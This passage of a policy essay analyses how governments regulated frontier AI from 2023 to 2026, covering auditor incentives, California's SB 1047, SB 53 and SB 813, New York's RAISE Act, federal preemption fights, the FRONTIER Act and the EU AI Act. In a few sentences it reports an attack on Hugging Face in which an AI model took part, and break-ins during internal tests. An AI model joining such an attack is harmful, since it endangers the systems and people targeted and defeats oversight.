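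Reputation works better for ordinary bonds, which default often enough to show whose grades are reliable. The mortgage securities were relatively new, and many failed at about the same time, after investors had bought them. A certificate that a model will not cause a catastrophe is more like a grade for those securities, since there may be no useful record of failures until a catastrophe has happened.

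### What California set up

California adopted a much weaker form of the idea when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names the organisation Fathom as the bill's source. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his proposal.

The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by January 1, 2028 how private auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether auditors have enough expertise, can assess the risks of an AI system and are independent of the companies they assess. Auditors may charge those companies market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. They must report every year on their methods and changes in their funding. The agency must set procedures for suspending or removing auditors,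 for example for conflicts of interest or conduct that casts doubt on their competence.

Developers do not have to hire an auditor, and an audit gives them no immunity. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The state must also announce that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. These provisions greatly reduce the danger that a certificate will shield a careless firm.

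They also give developers little reason to take part beyond pleasing customers or having some evidence to show a court. The law does not create a full regulatory market, because it sets no safety result that the auditors must achieve. An earlier draft would have gone further by creating a state commission to write both minimum standards and more demanding ones for advanced safety, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

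An auditor that could lose its state designation has a reason to be careful, much as it would under the vigilant incentive. But the agency would first have to notice that the auditor had missed something, and the companies being audited would still be paying the auditor.

Even an auditor that charges nothing may depend on the company it investigates. The evaluator METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney, SB 813's author. METR did the work with a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. SB 813 forbids auditors to have any "operational or management dependence" on the companies they assess, but the agency still has to decide whether free credits count as dependence.

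## What have governments done about AI risk from 2023 to 2026?

By December 2026, the European Union and the states of California, New York and Illinois had passed binding safety rules for frontier developers, but the US Congress had not. President Trump had tried to stop the states from writing their own rules, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord with him instead.

Each explanation of political failure predicts different government behavior. If legislators neglect AI, we would expect bills to stall in committee or fail with little attention. If the industry has captured them, drafts should get weaker in the ways the industry wants. If governments fear rival countries, officials should cite international competition and spare domestic companies from regulation. If officials honestly disagree about the danger, their stated reasons should match their decisions, and new evidence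 should change their minds.

The main difficulty is that a weak law fits several of these explanations. A legislature that cuts a fine from $10 million to $1 million may have given in to lobbyists or reasonably judged that an unproven danger did not justify a larger fine. The final text looks the same either way, so it helps to know what changed between drafts and whether officials applied their reasons consistently.

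### California vetoes one bill and signs another

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophes that harm people who never dealt with the developer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of advanced models to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and to have a way to turn off any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

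Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objects that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. One of the bill's sponsors, quoted by Scott Wiener's office, called the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety".

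Newsom's reasonable concern about smaller models was a reason to cover more models. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, the bill differs from SB 1047, which he had vetoed, much more in its requirements than in which models it covers.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
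|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year | Not required |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, SB 1047's first fine could have reached $100 million.

SB 53 mainly addresses information asymmetry. It requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage (text reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53*, 2025). The state can fine a developer for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own plan, according to Morrison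 Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

The last of these gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic weakened its safety policy in February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, although it blamed its competitors, not the law.

SB 53 also became weaker as it passed through the legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection and a fuller list from the California Legislature record that legislators:

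- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
- narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm;
- removed contractors from the protection for whistleblowers;
- let developers keep risk assessments of internally used models out of public view, with confidential summaries going to the state.

These changes all favoured developers, and two of them look unwise in hindsight, because the break-ins of 2026 happened during internal tests and near misses that harm nobody are among the best warnings of a larger accident. Still, the changes do not prove capture by Carpenter's standard, which also requires evidence that the industry pushed for them and that they hurt the public. Confidential reporting, for example, may keep useful information from attackers.

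There is also evidence of honest disagreement. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose 2025 report recommended transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, all of which SB 53 contains. A law that only requires companies to disclose information may also create less false security than one that is supposed to prevent disasters. Most likely, Newsom doubted the danger enough to want a law that would cost companies little, and the industry's opposition made a costlier one harder to sign. If this was capture, it was weak capture, since Californians are better off with SB 53 than with nothing.

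### New York, Illinois and Colorado

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments before signing it in December. According to her office's announcement, large developers must publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, or face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

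New York therefore ended up with the same fine for a first violation as California. The amount alone doesn't show whether developers won the same concession in both states or Hochul wanted New York's fine to match California's.

The Illinois legislature followed by passing SB 315 in the spring of 2026. IAPP's *A View from DC* describes it as the state's response to similar transparency laws in California and New York. Three such laws in less than a year suggest that legislators are paying attention to AI risk, at least in states that Democrats control. They also show that the industry could not prevent binding rules, though it may have helped to keep the requirements light.

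Colorado's 2024 AI Act dealt with a different externality, discrimination against people whom an AI system assesses for a job, a loan or a home. These people have no contract with the system's developer. The act required developers and users of such systems to take reasonable care, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation. It affected frontier developers only if their models made or shaped those decisions.

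xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the US Justice Department both sued over the act. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits are an obvious explanation, but critics such as Ball had also objected to the original law's paperwork. Colorado's legislators could have been persuaded, intimidated or both.

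### Washington tries to stop the states

The first federal rule for frontier developers lasted less than 15 months. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that made companies report training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The order is a clear example of a promise that the next government could break. Biden had used an order because Congress had passed no law, and any later president can revoke an order.

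Republicans in Congress then tried to bar states for ten years from enforcing their own AI laws. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium from a budget bill. If the industry controlled Congress, the vote should at least have been close. The margin probably exaggerates the opposition, because senators have little reason to defend a proposal that is about to lose. The vote also doesn't show that senators support federal rules. The many obstacles that keep Congress from regulating AI also make it hard for Congress to block state regulation.

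One argument for replacing state AI laws with a single national rule is that it would save money. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The association also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. But only three states had frontier safety laws by the middle of 2026, so most of the state laws have little to do with catastrophic risk.

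After losing in Congress, the administration tried to act alone. In November 2025, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On December 11, he signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied states with "onerous" AI laws part of the funding from a $42.5 billion broadband programme.

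The order aims to remove state laws that correct harms from AI, and it corrects none itself. EPIC argues that a president has no power to cancel state laws. As of late November 2026, it was still unclear whether a court would rule on the administration's legal theories before Congress passed a statute. But the administration could discourage state laws without winning in court.

In Utah, for example, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A state House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it "unfixable", and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Despite the White House's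 opposition, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary that June with 69.5% of the vote.

Supporters of a single national rule most often cite rivalry with China. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". But the administration that supports a single rule also approved exports of advanced chips to China, so fear of China does not explain its policy as a whole. A general dislike of regulation, which the industry shares and rewards, explains both decisions better.

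### The White House Accord

In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Trump and six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal safety controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord addresses information asymmetry, but companies face no fine for breaking their promises.

The signing ceremony shows that the government was paying attention. But Trump had ruled out slowing AI down, and a voluntary accord let him respond to public alarm without doing so. The companies gained too, since voluntary promises can weaken the case for a law. Rivalry and the industry's interests were both reasons to keep the accord voluntary, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

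### The FRONTIER Act

Congress came closest to binding rules with the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. According to LawAI, which studies AI law, Obernolte had looked for a Democratic partner for months. LawAI also reports that Trahan wrote that she was moved by the announcement of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cybersecurity, which suggests that new evidence changed at least one legislator's mind.

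In July they introduced the safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers of developers, each with all the duties of the tier below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
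| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire an independent auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Give a licensed verifier continuing access to check whether the precautions are adequate |

Violators would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Defying such an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

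The verifiers would have an incentive much like the "vigilant" one in *Both eyes open*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would take away a verifier's licence if a model it had checked proved badly protected, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier would risk only its licence.

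The bill's standard for adequate precautions is lenient, because a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, the firm facing a possible $1 trillion accident prefers to spend $230 million on safety and leave a 1% risk. The expected loss is $10 billion, so a model with $20 billion of expected benefits would pass. But spending a further $461 million on safety would reduce the expected loss by $9.9 billion. A better test would require each further precaution that is worth its cost. Federal officials might add such a test when they write the detailed requirements, but the definition does not require them to.

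Officials could also raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but they could not lower them to cover dangerous models that had become cheaper to train.

The emergency power has better protections against abuse by a later administration. A first order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days and need a new finding for each renewal, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The President could not restrict a model for this reason in any other way. These limits would make a strong power easier for both parties to accept. However, a court could review the first order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it.

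The bill had not reached a vote by December. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that lawmakers split up the June draft because it would otherwise have gone to as many as eight House committees. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, but Lau and colleagues report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go on without him. Any bill not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

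The delay is due partly to crowded committees and only slightly to disagreement about the safety duties. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. The main dispute is over what happens to the states' laws.

### A ceiling or a floor

Federal law can override state laws by setting a ceiling, which bars states from going further than the federal rule, or a floor, which overrides only weaker state laws. For example, if a federal law required developers to report incidents within seven days, a state could still require faster reporting if the rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

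| | Deadline in California (now 15 days) | Deadline in New York (72 hours under RAISE) |
|---|---|---|
| Federal ceiling | 7 days | 7 days |
| Federal floor | 7 days | 72 hours |

The June draft would have frozen state laws on how companies build AI models for three years. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would restrict states more narrowly, but with no expiry date. States could not impose new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general law, so an injured person could sue a developer for ordinary negligence. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53, RAISE and SB 315.

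The bill's ban on state duties would cover more companies than its federal duties. The federal duties would apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the ban would protect anyone who builds an AI model. A state could not require the developer of a small biology model to disclose its tests for catastrophic risks, even though federal law would not require this either. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for ignoring smaller, specialised models of this kind.

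A group of 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress on June 16 to drop the ceiling in the June draft, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast. They worried about acting too late. As Fiefia said of the freeze at a debate on December 1, "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Fiefia still wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

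That concession makes sense, because states, like countries, have little reason to consider harm beyond their borders, and companies and customers elsewhere pay much of the cost of a state's rules. Both are reasons for a national law, but not for one that bars states from setting stricter rules, because Congress may set its standard too low and then be unable to agree on raising it.

On November 19, two weeks after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan released an outline that changed the federal standard from a maximum for state rules to a minimum. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by December 1. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, made the opposing case in the same debate, arguing that companies need a consistent standard and that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most.

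How much a floor would cost companies depends on whether they could comply with every state's law by following the strictest one. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also satisfies a 15-day rule. But Schruers pointed to online safety laws that make companies verify users' ages while restricting the information they could use to do it, and following the stricter law does not resolve that conflict. Courts would also have to decide which laws are "more protective". For example, a state might allow more time for reports but require them for many more kinds of incident.

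A floor also makes a political deal harder. Obernolte's supporters mostly wanted a single national rule, and a floor would add federal duties without giving them one. Democrats will still need four Republican votes to pass most bills in the Senate, and Trump could veto the result. If the bill fails for these reasons, it will be because of an honest disagreement about who should regulate, made worse by the fear that Congress will not keep a weak national law up to date.

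### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose models directly. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to document them, give technical information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, pose a "systemic risk". Developers of these models must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

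The act therefore addresses both information asymmetry and harm to third parties. It also lets the European Commission classify a smaller model as posing a systemic risk, which partly answers Newsom's objection to SB 1047.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

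At almost the same time, the EU postponed other parts of the act. A law known as the Omnibus moved the duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, to December 2027, and those on AI built into regulated products to August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had argued that the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. That was a fair reason for some delay, but worries about European competitiveness also motivated the proposal.

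Capture by frontier developers is a poor explanation for this pattern, because the rules written for them took effect on time. The delay mostly helps the many companies that sell or use AI for particular tasks. Frontier developers may still have softened the code of practice that explains how to comply, as some of its critics claim. The Commission's use of its new powers will be a better test of capture, but by December it had held them for only four months.

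### What a fine means to a frontier developer

Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) that Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of more than $65 billion a year by the end of July. The table compares the maximum fines with a full year of revenue at that rate.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Share of $65 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.0015% |
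| RAISE, after a first violation | $3 million per violation | 0.005% |
| FRONTIER Act, one ordinary breach lasting a year | $365 million | 0.6% |
| EU AI Act | About $2 billion | 3% |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order for a year | $3.65 billion | 5.6% |

At that rate, Anthropic would earn enough to pay SB 53's maximum fine in about eight minutes. In the earlier worked example, spending the right amount on safety would leave the firm's owners $362 million worse off, so a $1 million fine would hardly affect their decision. SB 53 therefore has to work mainly by giving information to customers, journalists and courts.

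The EU's maximum fine is more than five times the $362 million the owners stand to gain. But they would still do better to take the risk if the Commission had less than about a 19% chance of catching the firm and imposing that fine. An order to withdraw a model from Europe could cost a developer more than the fine.

### Measures, outcomes and explanations

The last column gives the explanation that best fits the evidence above. Most of these judgments could change if internal messages or lobbying records became public.

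| Measure | Uncorrected cost | Outcome by December 2026 | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | Information asymmetry | Revoked in January 2025 | A promise the next government could break |
| SB 1047, California | Catastrophic harm to third parties | Vetoed in 2024 | Honest doubt, reinforced by industry pressure |
| SB 53, California | Information asymmetry | In force, weaker than first drafted | Honest compromise or weak capture |
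| RAISE Act, New York | Information asymmetry | Signed with lower fines; in force from January 2027 | The same, plus a wish to match California |
| SB 315, Illinois | Information asymmetry | Passed in 2026 | Counts against inattention |
| Colorado's AI Act | Discrimination against third parties | Replaced by a notice-based law | Federal and industry pressure; honest doubt about the original |
| Ten-year moratorium on state laws | None; it would have blocked corrections | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 | Counts against capture of Congress |
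| Executive Order 14365 | None; it discourages corrections | In force | Dislike of regulation, with rivalry as the stated reason |
| White House Accord | Information asymmetry | Signed; voluntary | Rivalry and industry interests together |
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic harm; information asymmetry | No vote; Trahan is rewriting it | Honest dispute over state powers; crowded committees |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Catastrophic harm; information asymmetry | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | Counts against strong capture |
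| EU duties on high-risk uses | Harm to people whom AI systems assess | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Unready standards; fear of losing competitiveness |
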